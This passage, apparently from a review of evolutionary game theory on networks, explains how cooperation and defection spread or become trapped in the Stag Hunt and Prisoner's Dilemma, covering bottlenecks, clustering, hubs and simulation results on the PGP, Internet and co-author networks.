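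That person keeps switching between cooperating and defecting. In the Stag Hunt with T = 0.6 and S = −0.6, suppose the hub has ten links, nine of them to people who always cooperate and the tenth to this person. When this person cooperates, they earn 0.4 and the next defector earns 0.6, so they have a 3.1 per cent chance per round of switching to defection. When they defect, they earn 0.6 and the hub earns 8.4, so they have a 24 per cent chance per round of switching back. They therefore cooperate about 89 per cent of the time. By the same calculation, in the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, they cooperate about 58 per cent of the time.

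Poncela and colleagues note that this is general. Under the replicator rule, a player who always defects can't neighbour one who always cooperates unless the two earn exactly the same. Otherwise, the one who earned less would eventually copy the other. So, apart from such ties, if both kinds exist, players who keep switching strategy must separate them. Ties occur in simulations with round numbers. At T = 0.5 and S = −0.5, both players at the border of a branch earn 0.5, so neither ever copies the other.

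Floría and colleagues prove that such a mixture can last forever. In their model, two hubs without a link to each other share a group of followers. One hub starts as a defector. The other starts as a cooperator and also has a group of loyal neighbours of its own, all cooperators. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the defecting hub is always safe, since it earns at least T from any cooperator who might tempt it and at least as much as that cooperator from the followers they share. The cooperating hub is safe if the number of its loyal neighbours exceeds

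T(h + 1) − fS,

where f is the number of shared followers and h is the highest number of links that any of them has to the others. With T = 1.5, S = −0.5 and ten followers who have no links to each other, that is 6.5, so seven loyal neighbours suffice. Even if all ten followers defect at once, the hub earns 7 − 5 = 2 and each follower 1.5. Followers always have some chance of copying either hub, so they go on switching without end.

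The condition on loyal neighbours also shows how a trap can destroy cooperation under the replicator rule. In the eight-person network at T = 0.6 and S = −0.6, Gita and Hugo can never switch to cooperating, because Dan, Eva and Finn always earn less than those two when they cooperate. Dan, Eva and Finn keep switching between cooperating and defecting. Ana has two loyal neighbours, Ben and Cleo, but she would need more than 0.6 + 1.8 = 2.4 to keep earning more than Dan, Eva and Finn when all three defect. When that happens, Ana earns only 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 and each of the three earns 0.6. None of them will then copy her, and she will eventually copy one of them. Ben and Cleo then switch to defecting too.

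Starting with six cooperators, it takes about 140 rounds on average for all three to defect at once. Under unconditional imitation, the six would have cooperated forever. One more neighbour who always cooperated would have kept Ana cooperating, since she would then earn at least 1.2. Small regions of trapped defectors can eventually turn a modest hub to defection, but not a large one.

The replicator rule also makes a defecting community harder to convert to cooperation. In the example with T = 0.4, the defecting hub has only about a 1 in 700 chance per round of copying its one cooperating neighbour. Once it cooperates, it has about a 1 in 5 chance of switching back.

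Burgio and colleagues describe the same endless switching in a different game. Players pay into a common pot, which is multiplied by a factor α and split equally among the group. For pairs with α = 1.5, this game has the payoffs T = 1.5 and S = −0.5. A player who bridges a cooperating and a defecting group copies one side, then the other, so neither strategy spreads past that player. They point out that this requires players to have unequal numbers of links. In the example, the bridging player, who has two links, returns to cooperation only if the cooperating neighbour has more than three links.

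Burgio and colleagues' players use a third copying rule, which sometimes lets a player adopt the strategy of a poorer neighbour, and the traps depend on how rarely this happens. On one type of network with hubs, up to 12 in 100 runs were still divided after 20,000 rounds. When copying depended ten times less strongly on payoffs, this fell to about 2 in 100.

### Where traps help and where they harm

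Whether a trap helps cooperation depends on how the rest of the network would behave without it. The table covers regions that have already formed. The calculated limits apply to the structures above, and the value of 0.6 comes from the rewired PGP network.

| Game and payoffs | What happens at the trap | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmony | Cooperation passes branches and forks. A defector between two cooperators with two links each holds out if T > (1 + S)/2 | Slight harm |
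| Stag Hunt, T < 1 + S | Cooperation passes branches but stops at n-way forks if T > 1 + nS | Harm, because everyone could cooperate |
| Stag Hunt, T > 1 + S, up to about T = 0.6 on the line S = −T | Cooperation stops at branches and forks | Harm, because a network without traps would still reach full cooperation |
| Stag Hunt, higher T or lower S | Cooperation stops, but cooperators with more than T − S + 1 links withstand a single defecting neighbour | Help, because defection would otherwise win |
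| Prisoner's Dilemma, T just above 1 and S close to 0 | As in the row above | Harm on networks where hubs would spread cooperation to nearly everyone |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, higher T or lower S | As in the row above, with three to five links needed | Help, because defection would otherwise spread |
| Snowdrift | Cooperation stops at branches if T > 1 + S but passes forks more easily | Probably slight, because the two strategies can coexist anyway |

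## Trees, loops and triangles: is clustering the cause?

Triangles can help cooperation spread, but they can also form a trap that keeps it out. In the eight-person network, adding a link between Dan and Eva closes two triangles and leads Gita to cooperate, while a clique with a single entrance is full of triangles and can keep defecting. PGP users are strongly clustered, so triangles might be what divides them. Roca and colleagues tested this on a rewired PGP network and on artificial networks with hardly any triangles.

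### Rewiring the PGP network without losing triangles

For the rewired PGP network, they used the rewiring that preserves the degrees of linked pairs, with an added condition. The program picks two links and makes the exchange only if the new links would belong to as many triangles as the old ones. In the eight-person network, it would reject the exchange that links Finn to Dan and Gita to Hugo, because this would create a second triangle, Ana–Dan–Finn.

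The rewired network had as many triangles as the original, but the divided end states disappeared along the line S = −T. The extra triangles only shifted the value of T at which the population switches from cooperation to defection, as clustering does on grids.

Roca and colleagues summarise this as "Clustering is irrelevant to topological traps", but the test cannot show that much. The rewiring kept the total number of triangles but removed them from around people with few links, whose links had to change for coordination to succeed. The triangles probably moved towards well-connected users, who are more likely to have neighbours in common. Roca and colleagues equate the lost triangles with the patterns among triples that produce the traps, and concede that it is virtually impossible to change how clustering varies with degree without changing those patterns.

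Triangles among people with few links could well be part of a trap. Suppose three defectors are all linked to each other, and one of them is also linked to a cooperator with a high payoff. Six of their seven link ends stay inside the group. By the condition for cliques, cooperation takes over the group only if T is below 1/3, compared with 1/2 for a plain branch. If the three had the same degrees but no links to each other, all seven link ends would lead outside. When degrees are fixed, a triangle at the edge of a network therefore uses up links through which cooperation could have spread inward.

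The test does show that a high triangle count is not enough to divide a population.

### A tree and two networks with loops

Triangles are not necessary for traps either. Roca and colleagues ran the same games on three Barabási–Albert networks of 10,000 players, in which each newcomer brought one, two or four links respectively, giving mean degrees of 2, 4 and 8. Clustering was zero in the first network and below 0.01 in the other two. Coordination often failed on the first network but not on the others.

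When each newcomer forms only one link, the network is a tree. All of a newcomer's paths to the rest of the network initially run through the existing player it joins. The 10,000 players have 9,999 links, the fewest that can connect them all, and cutting any link splits the network in two.

When each newcomer makes two links, it lies on a loop from the start, as in the networks that Antonioni and Tomassini grew. The finished network has about 10,000 independent loops, one for each link beyond the minimum needed to connect all the players. Very few of these loops are triangles, because a triangle forms only when the newcomer links to two players who are already neighbours, which is rare in a large network.

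But the extra link also raises payoffs. At T = 0.6 and S = −0.6, only cooperators with at least three links can spread cooperation into a defecting region. In a large tree of this kind, only about one player in six has that many. With two links per newcomer, half of the players do, and with four, all do. The test therefore can't separate the benefit of alternative routes from that of having more neighbours. No comparison with a tree could separate them cleanly, because a tree's mean degree is always just under 2 and a connected network of the same size with many loops must have more links.

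The PGP network has a higher mean degree (4.55) than the Barabási–Albert network with two links per newcomer, and more independent loops (about 13,600). Its players still fail to coordinate, so neither the number of links nor the number of loops can be decisive on its own. The two networks differ in where their loops are. The Barabási–Albert method puts every newcomer on a loop, while most PGP users lie outside the 2-core, in branches without loops.

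### How triangles help on grids

Why would triangles shift the point at which cooperation gives way to defection? The effect is easiest to see where all degrees are equal. In their study of grids, Roca and colleagues compared each grid with random networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours as on the grid. Having a few fixed partners can itself change the outcome, and this comparison removes that effect. There were 10,000 players, half of them cooperators at the start. Under the replicator rule, the results were:

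| Neighbours | Grid | Clustering | Cooperation compared with the random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Square | 0 | About the same |
| 6 | Triangular | 0.40 | Much higher in the Stag Hunt, somewhat lower in Snowdrift |
| 8 | Square, with diagonal neighbours | 0.43 | Much higher in the Stag Hunt, somewhat lower in Snowdrift |

As the number of neighbours rose, the effect of having fixed partners faded on the random networks but grew on the grids. Roca and colleagues use this to resolve a disagreement in earlier work. One study had found that random networks support cooperation as well as grids do, but its grids had four neighbours per player and therefore no triangles. Two studies that credited clustering with supporting cooperation had used grids with eight neighbours per player, which do contain triangles.

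To see what triangles contribute, suppose that a straight border separates cooperators from defectors on a grid with eight neighbours, again with T = 0.6 and S = −0.6. Each cooperator at the border has five cooperating and three defecting neighbours and earns 5 − 1.8 = 3.2. Each defector at the border has three cooperating neighbours and earns 1.8. Under unconditional imitation, the whole row of defectors at the border switches to cooperation at once. Each of them then has five cooperating neighbours, so the next row of defectors switches too.

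On a random network where each player has eight neighbours, a player who has just copied a cooperator at the border usually has no other link to the cooperating region. With seven defecting neighbours, this player earns 1 − 4.2 = −3.2, and cooperation stops spreading, as it would at a seven-way fork. Cooperation still often wins on random networks, because half of the players start as cooperators and there are few large regions of only defectors.

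On the grid with eight neighbours, cooperators advance across a straight border if 5 + 3S > 3T, that is, if T − S < 5/3. About 94 per cent of the Stag Hunt quadrant meets this condition. With six neighbours, the limit is 2, and every Stag Hunt meets it.

Triangles thus keep cooperators together, so the share of cooperators among a player's neighbours is higher in a cooperating patch than in the whole population. In the Stag Hunt, a patch grows if this share is above the mixed point, but in Snowdrift a share above the mixed point favours defectors. With T = 1.5 and S = 0.5, for example, the mixed point is 0.5. In a patch where 70 per cent of neighbours cooperate, a defector earns 1.05 per link and a cooperator only 0.85, so the patch dissolves.

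Roca and colleagues also reshuffled 1 per cent of the grids' links. This creates shortcuts that bring distant players much closer together but leaves most triangles in place. The populations settled faster, but their final cooperation levels hardly changed. The difference between grids and random networks therefore comes from the triangles, not the long distances.

### How far this depends on the copying rule

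The benefit of triangles varies widely under the other copying rules that Roca and colleagues tried. The table compares grids where each node has six or eight neighbours to random networks of the same degree.

| Copying rule | Stag Hunt | Snowdrift | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional imitation | Almost full cooperation | More cooperation | More cooperation |
| Replicator rule | Much more cooperation | Somewhat less | Hardly any effect |
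| Moran rule | Slightly more cooperation | Hardly any effect | Hardly any effect |

Under unconditional imitation on the grid with eight neighbours, cooperators never lose ground at a straight border with defectors. Each cooperator at the border has a cooperating neighbour further inside who earns 8, while the defectors at the border earn at most 6. Cooperators gain ground even in some Prisoner's Dilemmas, for example at T = 1.3 and S = −0.3.

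A two-by-three block of cooperators already has a straight edge long enough for the block to grow. If a third of the players start as cooperators, a grid of 10,000 players contains about 27 such blocks on average. This explains why the outcome was the same whether a third, half or two thirds of the players cooperated at the start.

Under the replicator rule, chance makes the borders ragged, and the outcome in the Stag Hunt depends on the starting share of cooperators. The Moran rule, which allows mistakes in copying, weakens the effect further. When payoffs barely influence copying, the effect of the grid is small and goes in the same direction in the Stag Hunt and Snowdrift. The only benefit of clustering that appeared under all three rules in the table was more cooperation in the Stag Hunt.

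The effect of network structure on cooperation largely disappears when players don't copy their neighbours. In *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) instead let each player choose the best reply to the neighbours' last choices. When half of the players started as cooperators, grids, random networks and scale-free networks all gave nearly the same results as a population in which everyone meets everyone.

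### More clustering does not always mean more cooperation

In *The topological issues of cooperation*, Kuperman and Risau-Gusman (2011) studied the Prisoner's Dilemma with S = 1 − T on networks between two extremes, grids and random networks. They started from grids and rings in which everyone had four, six or eight neighbours, and swapped links until clustering reached a chosen value. Most of their results are for unconditional imitation.

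With half of the players cooperating at the start, the original grids and rings ended with more cooperation than fully random networks. Between these extremes, cooperation didn't always rise steadily with clustering. At the same clustering and temptation, networks made from grids had more cooperation than those made from rings, so clustering alone doesn't determine the outcome. On rings, exchanging a few links cut cooperation abruptly. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman explain that a group of cooperators on a ring can expand only at its two ends, so a few changed links at each end can stop it. This resembles a bottleneck, even though all players have the same number of neighbours.

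When only 10 per cent of players started as cooperators, cooperators died out in more runs on grids than on random networks. The reversal comes from what happens to small groups of cooperators. Suppose each player has eight neighbours, T = 1.05 and S = −0.05. A cooperator with two cooperating neighbours then earns 2 − 0.3 = 1.7. On a random network, each surrounding defector is usually linked to only one of these three cooperators and earns 1.05, so the group survives. On a grid, some defector is always linked to at least two of them and earns 2.1 or more. Triangles put defectors, as well as cooperators, in contact with several cooperators at once.

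A square of four cooperators grows on the grid, because each earns 2.75 and no defector touches more than two of them. But when 10 per cent of the 1,000 players start as cooperators, only about one run in ten begins with such a square.

### Triangles that connect and triangles that close off

How triangles connect to each other also matters. In their 2009 review, Roca and colleagues warn that a network of cliques with few links between them behaves like a square grid where each node has four neighbours, even though its clustering is high and the grid's is zero.

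*Evolutionary games on graphs*, a long review of the field, compares two networks in which everyone has four neighbours. On the kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles that touch at their corners, everyone belongs to two triangles. Two of the six pairs of each player's neighbours are linked, so clustering is 0.33. In the other network, everyone belongs to a clique of four and has one link outside it, so clustering is 0.5. Yet as mistakes in copying become rare, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma survives on the kagome lattice and dies out on the more clustered network.

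The payoffs explain why. Suppose T = 1.2 and S = 0, and a cooperator on the kagome lattice has two cooperating neighbours in one triangle and two defecting neighbours in the other:

1. The cooperator earns 2 and each of the two defectors earns 1.2, so one of them can switch.
2. The remaining defector now exploits two cooperators and earns 2.4. But the original cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3, so the remaining defector can switch as well.
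3. The two new cooperators earn 2 each, and the defectors in the next triangles earn 1.2, so the same steps can repeat there.

In a clique of four defectors, a member whose outside neighbour cooperates can also switch. That member then earns 1, and the other three earn 1.2 each by exploiting the new cooperator. They have no reason to switch unless they too have a cooperating neighbour outside. If two members switch, they earn 2 each and the other two earn 2.4 each. Cooperation can't spread inside the clique at any T above 1.

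*Phase diagrams for Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices* therefore proposes that a chain of overlapping triangles running through the whole network sustains cooperation. This remains a conjecture, and it applies to networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours and mistakes are very rare. For random networks in which everyone has four neighbours, *Cooperation in noisy case* reports that when mistakes are frequent, cooperators withstand the most temptation on networks with as few loops as possible. When mistakes are rare, the best networks consist of triangles joined at single players.

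Triangles may also produce traps of their own. Burgio and colleagues ran their common-pot game on networks of 500 players in which every link belongs to a triangle. The triangles overlap throughout the network, so no bottleneck can form. Still, at some values of the pot's multiplier, up to 40 in 100 runs failed to reach a uniform population. Runs still failed this way after a rewiring that kept each player's degree and clustering, but not after one that kept the degrees of linked triples and let clustering fall from 0.73 to about 0.1.

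On the PGP network, traps survived the rewiring that preserves triples, but that procedure differs from the one Burgio and colleagues used. Theirs can turn a closed triangle into an open triple as long as the degrees match, while the PGP rewiring left the network almost unchanged, so it presumably kept the triangles too. Burgio and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks are associated with low clustering and that other kinds of trap need high clustering around individual players. Their rewired networks support the claim about other traps, but for bottlenecks they rely mainly on agreement with the PGP study, since the networks in their published comparison could not contain bottlenecks.

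## Highly clustered networks with hubs: model networks, the Internet and arXiv co-authors

Barabási–Albert networks have hubs but almost no triangles, while many real networks have many of both. In *Enhancement of cooperation in highly clustered scale-free networks*, Assenza, Gómez-Gardeñes and Latora (2008) added triangles to a network with hubs to see how they affect cooperation.

Their networks have 5,000 players and grow one player at a time. Each newcomer makes three links. The first goes to an existing player, chosen with probability proportional to degree. With probability p, each of the other two goes to a random neighbour of that first contact, which closes a triangle. Otherwise it goes to another player chosen by degree. Raising p lifts the average clustering from about 0 to 0.65 without changing the distribution of degrees or making well-connected players more likely to link to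 each other.

Assenza and colleagues ran the Prisoner's Dilemma with S = 0 under the replicator rule, averaging 1,000 runs per setting. On networks without clustering, cooperation declined steadily as the temptation T rose. With clustering of 0.65, nearly everyone cooperated at every T up to 2, and then cooperation fell to zero between 2 and 2.5. Cooperation approached zero more slowly on the unclustered networks, so a few cooperators remained there at values of T where none survived on the clustered networks.

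### What triangles do for a hub's followers

In both kinds of network, the most recently added nodes have few links and tend to copy a hub. When clustering is high, they are also linked to each other, so they earn something that doesn't depend on the hub.

Suppose a hub has 20 followers with no outside contacts, T = 1.5 and S = 0. They all cooperate until the hub copies a defector from elsewhere and earns 30. If the followers have no links to each other, each earns 0 and has only the hub to copy, so all 20 defect after one round. If the followers are linked in pairs, each still earns 1 from their partner and picks the hub for comparison only half the time. Each follower then has a 48 per cent chance of defecting, so about ten of the 20 still cooperate after the first round.

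This matters if the first hub soon copies another hub and cooperates again. Without the pairs, it then earns 1 from the hub it copied and nothing from its followers, who each earn 1.5 by exploiting it and so have no reason to copy it. With the pairs, several followers still cooperate, so the hub earns more than any defecting follower and can convert the rest.

To explain the sudden collapse, Assenza and colleagues looked at how often players of each degree cooperate. In unclustered networks, as Poncela and colleagues had found, players above a certain degree cooperate and most of those below it defect. This threshold rises with T, so defectors take over one degree after another, reaching the hubs last. With clustering of 0.65 there is no such threshold. By the time average cooperation had dropped to 35 per cent, players of every degree were defecting some of the time.

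The links between followers may contribute to this. In the example above, a follower who defects while the hub and the partner still cooperate earns 3, and the partner earns only 1. The partner can then copy the defector directly, even though the hub still cooperates. A follower linked only to the hub has no other follower to copy.

These networks don't have the branches that trap strategies on the PGP network, because every new node joins with three links. The result therefore shows the effect of triangles when there are plenty of alternative paths.

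### Clustered networks where cooperation does badly

Other networks have hubs and triangles but support little cooperation. Li, Wu and colleagues (2009), in *Prisoner's dilemma in structured scale-free networks*, found that a highly clustered scale-free network inhibited cooperation. They attribute this to other features of the network rather than to its clustering. Its old nodes are not especially likely to link to each other, unlike those in a Barabási–Albert network, and distances between players are long.

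Nath, Sinha and Roy (2021), in *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation*, object that Assenza and colleagues kept the distribution of degrees but probably not the exact list of degrees. They randomly rewired Barabási–Albert networks of 1,024 players while keeping each player's degree. They measured how strongly hubs connect to each other by multiplying the degrees at the two ends of each link, adding up the products and dividing by the largest total possible with the same degrees. Cooperation was highest when this measure was between 0.35 and 0.45, and lowest when it was close to 1.

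As the measure rose, triangles around the cooperating hubs became more common and cooperation fell. Nath and colleagues conclude that clustering among hubs works against cooperation. But their swaps also added direct links between hubs, through which a defecting hub can convert a cooperating one. In one of their small examples, with T = 1.01, a cooperating hub that compares itself with a defecting hub copies it about 21 per cent of the time. Their result doesn't contradict the benefit of triangles among followers, since clustering in the networks of Assenza and colleagues is highest around players with few links.

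This complicates Santos and colleagues' explanation of cooperation on Barabási–Albert networks, which relied on links between hubs. Some such links may help cooperators form a group, but too many leave the group vulnerable to a single defecting hub.

### A map in which similar nodes lie close together

Average clustering does not show where a network's triangles are. Kleineberg (2017), in *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks*, used a map of the network to find which parts cooperate.

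The map is a disc, with hubs near the centre and nodes with few links near the edge. Nodes at nearly the same angle around the disc count as similar. The chance of a link depends on a distance that combines the nodes' angles with how far they are from the centre. Two nodes with few links are usually neighbours only if their angles are nearly the same, while a hub has neighbours at all angles. Triangles arise because two nodes that are both close to a third are also fairly close to each other.

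For a real network, a program searches for the node positions that make the observed links most probable. The program uses only the links, but the positions can reflect other properties of the nodes. On the map of the Internet, for example, networks from the same country lie close together.

Kleineberg's players total their payoffs, but their copying rule differs from those used so far. Player i picks a random neighbour j and copies j with probability

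p = 1/(1 + e^(−(π_j − π_i)/K)), with K = 0.5.

Players copy a neighbour 88 per cent of the time if the neighbour earned 1 more than they did, 50 per cent if the neighbour earned the same and 12 per cent if the neighbour earned 1 less. This rule lets players escape the smallest traps. In the eight-person network, Hugo earned 0.6 as a defector and Finn 0.4 as a cooperator, so Hugo never copied Finn under the earlier rules, but under this one he would do so 40 per cent of the time. If a population stays divided under this rule, the obstacle must be larger than a single branch.

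Kleineberg ran the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 1.2 and S = −0.2 on an artificial network of 5,000 players with clustering of about 0.5. Half of the players, chosen at random, started as cooperators. Cooperation fell at first, but the surviving cooperators were concentrated at certain angles on the network's circular map, and cooperation then spread to players nearby. After 100,000 rounds, the map had cooperating and defecting regions, and only players at the borders kept switching strategies. In 1,000 runs on a larger network, many populations became almost uniform, and others remained divided into regions.

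Such regions also form without social dilemmas. In *Multiscale Voter Model on Real Networks* (2021), people copy each other's opinions and receive no payoffs, yet long-lasting regions of a single opinion form on similar maps.

### Three ways to place the cooperators

Kleineberg then used two real networks to test whether hubs or regions are better at sustaining cooperation. In the first, each node is a part of the Internet run by one company or organisation, and links join parts that exchange traffic using the IPv6 addressing system. The second links researchers who have written a paper together about molecular networks in the online archive arXiv.

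| | Internet (IPv6) | arXiv co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 5,162 | 1,905 |
| Mean degree | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Average clustering | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Exponent of the degree distribution | 2.1 | 3.9 |

With these exponents, nodes with twice the degree are about a quarter as common on the Internet and a fifteenth as common among the co-authors, so the Internet has much larger hubs.

Half of the players always started as cooperators, but Kleineberg placed them in three different ways:

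- at random;
- mostly on hubs, by choosing players with a probability proportional to their degree;
- in one region, by choosing everyone in one half of the clock.

Kleineberg counted cooperation as sustained if, on average over 50 runs, more than 30 per cent of players cooperated at the end. This threshold is low, since 50 per cent cooperated at the start.

| Cooperators start | Internet (IPv6) | arXiv co-authors |
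|---|---|---|
| At random | Sustained over the narrowest range of S and T | Sustained over the narrowest range |
| Mostly on hubs | Sustained over the widest range | Sustained only where a region would also succeed |
| In one region | Sustained over part of the range where hubs succeed | Sustained over the widest range |

Cooperating hubs thus did best on the Internet, while a cooperating region did best among the co-authors. The same contrast appeared in artificial networks, where hubs were more effective with an exponent of 2.4 and clustering of 0.5, and a region was more effective with an exponent of 2.9 and clustering of 0.6.

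To separate the effects of hubs and triangles, Kleineberg varied both on networks of 20,000 players with a mean degree of about 6, keeping T = 1.5 and S = −0.5. When the initial cooperators were placed at random, cooperation ended very low on every network, regardless of degree inequality or clustering. Assenza and colleagues had found almost full cooperation at T = 1.5, but with S = 0, where a cooperator who meets a defector gets a payoff of zero instead of a negative one. Differences in the copying rule may also explain part of the gap. The benefit of triangles in scale-free networks does not extend to every Prisoner's Dilemma.

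Cooperating hubs spread their strategy to most of the network if degrees were unequal enough, and clustering helped them. On networks with smaller hubs, defection eventually won even though the hubs had started as cooperators. A cooperating region showed the opposite pattern: it survived on networks with smaller hubs and disappeared on those with very large ones. Kleineberg gives three approximate conditions for its survival:

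1. The region contains more than about 1,000 players.
2. Average clustering is above 0.5.
3. The exponent is above 2.5, so the hubs are not too large.

Cooperation depends on the number of players in each region rather than in the whole network. It fell when Kleineberg divided the cooperators among several regions, but networks of different sizes gave the same results for regions of the same size. The Internet does not meet the second and third conditions. The co-author network meets both, although half of it is only about 950 players, just below the size in the first condition.

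### Links across the border

Kleineberg's explanation is that cooperators gathered in one region are protected because they have few links to defectors. In a small example where a quarter of the players cooperate, 53 links join a cooperator to a defector if the cooperators all lie in one region of the map, compared with 125 if they form a connected group spread all the way around it. In the larger simulations, cooperators who started as a connected but scattered group did as badly as those placed at random, so being connected to each other is not enough.

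A simple calculation shows why the number of these links matters so much. Suppose a cooperator and a defector at the border each have k links, of which d cross it. The cooperator earns k − d + dS and the defector earns dT, so the cooperator is ahead if

d/k < 1/(1 + T − S).

With T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, the limit is one third. A cooperator with six links, one of which crosses the border, earns 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, and the defector opposite earns 1.5. If three links cross, the cooperator earns 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 and the defector earns 4.5. When cooperators are placed at random at the start, about half of everyone's links join opposite strategies, well above the limit.

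Each of Kleineberg's conditions reduces the share of links that cross the border of a cooperating region. A larger region has proportionally less border, and triangles keep links local. Large hubs increase the share, because their neighbours lie all around the map. If a cooperating region covers half of the map, nearly half of a hub's links may cross the border, so a defecting hub outside the region earns more than a cooperating hub inside it. Heterogeneity can therefore hinder cooperation. This problem hardly arises when the cooperators start on the hubs, because few defecting hubs are left to compete with them.

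The border also keeps cooperation from spreading. When half of the network started as a cooperating region, the final share of cooperators rose towards 50 per cent as Kleineberg increased the network's size, then levelled off there. If a defector with six links, two of them to cooperators, switches to cooperation, it earns 2 − 2 = 0, while a neighbouring defector who exploits the new cooperator earns at least 1.5. The switch is therefore unlikely to last.

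In a Stag Hunt, the same obstacle could preserve a defecting region, unless several players at the border switched together.

*Collective navigation of complex networks* uses the same Internet map for a different game, in which cooperators help pass on messages. A small, randomly chosen share of players start as cooperators. Their number falls at first, but some local groups survive because messages between nearby nodes need only local help. If successful messages are valuable enough, these groups earn more than the defectors around them, expand and eventually merge.

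### When the starting strategies decide everything

Kleineberg and Helbing (2017), in *Topological enslavement in evolutionary games on correlated multiplex networks*, found an extreme case of the outcome depending on the starting conditions. Their 4,000 players interact in several networks at once, such as work, friends and family, and can cooperate in one network while defecting in another. When players compare themselves with a neighbour, they see the neighbour's average payoff across all networks but copy only the strategy from one of them.

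In one of their examples, the same person is the hub of three small networks, each with four other players, and T = 1.5 and S = −0.5. In the first network, the hub cooperates with one cooperator and three defectors and earns −0.5, while one of those defectors earns 1.5. But the hub does well by defecting in the other two networks, so it averages 1.83 across all three, while the defector averages 0.17. The defector will probably copy the hub and start cooperating in the first network, even though the hub earned less than the defector there.

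When 16 networks shared the same hubs, about half of the players cooperated at the end, almost regardless of the payoffs S and T. Each network finished close to full cooperation or full defection, depending on whether its hubs began as cooperators or defectors. If 30 per cent of players began as cooperators, about 30 per cent of the networks became cooperative. Networks with clustering of 0.4 behaved in the same way as Barabási–Albert networks. When the hubs of one network were ordinary players in the others, the outcome again depended on the payoffs.

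This protects cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma but reduces it in the Harmony game. The review *Dynamical processes and emergent behaviors in multiplex networks* (2026) notes that defectors survive over a wide range of Harmony games in multiplex networks, whereas single networks always reach full cooperation.

The starting shares of each strategy also matter more on unequal networks when players choose best replies instead of copying others. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) finds that unequal degrees widen the range of starting shares from which a population can shift to the better outcome, which makes the result harder to predict.

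### Later tests on real clustered networks

Ortiz, García-Pérez and Serrano (2020), in *Geometric detection of hierarchical backbones in real networks*, tested the importance of links between distant regions by removing them. They mapped four networks with clustering between 0.50 and 0.82: email between 182 addresses at the energy company Enron, a larger Internet network with 23,752 nodes, chemicals that take part in the same reactions in human cells, and chords that follow each other in Western pop music. They then deleted the links between nodes that were unusually dissimilar given their degrees, and ran the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 1.5 and S = −0.5.

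The pruned networks generally ended with at least as much cooperation as the originals, over many starting shares of cooperators. The gains were clearest for the networks of chemicals and chords. In one version of the chord network, pruning removed almost three quarters of the links but kept more than four fifths of the nodes. When 80 per cent of the nodes started as cooperators, this pruned network ended with about eight times as much cooperation as the original.

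Fewer links alone can favour cooperation, so Ortiz and colleagues also deleted the same number of links at random. This produced no substantial gain, which supports Kleineberg's explanation. The evidence on human contact is more limited, because only the Enron network records it and its gains were smaller.

Cameron and Cintrón-Arias (2020), in *Prisoner's Dilemma on Real Social Networks*, simulated the prisoner's dilemma on Facebook friendships at the California Institute of Technology in September 2005. The main part of this network has 762 people, an average of 44 friends each and a clustering of 0.41. Cooperating cost 1 and gave each friend a benefit of 150. Each run started with a random share of cooperators. After a million steps, the median share over 100 runs was 84 per cent, but individual runs ranged from 22 to 100 per cent.

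On the scale used here, those payoffs are T = 1.007 and S = −0.007, so cooperators risked almost nothing. When the benefit was only about 44 times the cost, cooperation fell to very low levels. Cameron and Cintrón-Arias didn't run the game on a shuffled version of the network, so the clustering may have had little to do with the high median.

Weakening links between hubs is a less drastic alternative to deleting them. Wang and colleagues propose a rule that makes a link weaker the more neighbours its two nodes have. They examined it on 13 real networks, including Facebook, email and co-author networks, and conclude that it robustly promotes cooperation, though their theory assumes averaged payoffs and weak selection.

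## Bottlenecks without unequal degrees, and without imitation

Roca and colleagues trace bottlenecks to differences in degree between neighbours and a shortage of alternative paths, and all their simulated players copy successful neighbours. None of these conditions is necessary. Cooperation and defection can settle side by side when everyone has the same number of links, when the network has plenty of alternative paths, and when players ignore their neighbours' payoffs and work out their own best choice. But the divisions are then often rarer or more fragile, or form at different links.

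### Blocks and stars among players with eight neighbours

Segovia-Martin gave each of 10,000 players eight neighbours, so no link joined a poorly connected player to a better connected one. The players occupied either a 100 × 100 grid whose opposite edges join or a single random network. S was 0, half of the players started as cooperators, and everyone used unconditional imitation. Segovia-Martin did 1,000 runs of 100 rounds on each network at 24 values of T. The average cooperation levels at some of them were:

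| T | Grid | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 94.5% | 91.4% |
| 1.15 | 88.2% | 63.5% |
| 1.30 | 90.3% | 43.4% |
| 1.50 | 90.1% | 7.1% |
| 1.60 | 43.0% | 0.2% |
| 1.65 | 20.9% | 0.3% |
| 1.70 | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| 1.80 | 0.005% | 0.4% |
| 2.00 | 0.0008% | 0.03% |

Cooperation on the grid practically disappears at T = 5/3. The payoffs of a 3 × 3 block of cooperators surrounded by defectors explain why. The cooperator in the centre has eight cooperating neighbours and earns 8, those in the middle of each side earn 5, and those at the corners earn 3. The richest defectors are opposite the middle of a side. Each exploits three cooperators and earns 3T, which equals 5 at T = 5/3.

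- If T is below 5/3, these defectors earn less than the 5 of the cooperator opposite them. They copy that cooperator, and the block grows.
- If T is between 5/3 and 8/3, no defector next to the block sees a cooperator who earns more than 3T. But every cooperator in the block is next to the centre, whose 8 is more than 3T, so nobody in the block defects either. The block stays as it is.

A 2 × 2 block has no such centre, and it vanishes at T = 1.7 because its members earn 3 each while a defector beside it earns 3.4. On the grid, the only groups that lasted above T = 5/3 were full rectangles of at least 3 × 3.

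Such survivors are rare. A given 3 × 3 block has a 1 in 512 chance of starting with nine cooperators, so an average run starts with about 20 of these blocks. After 100 rounds, only 0.23 groups per run were left at T = 1.7, 0.05 at T = 1.8, and 0.008 at T = 2, or eight groups in 1,000 runs. Blocks are vulnerable in the early rounds because nearby defectors also exploit other cooperators. At T = 1.7, a defector with five cooperating neighbours earns 8.5, more than the cooperator at the centre of the block.

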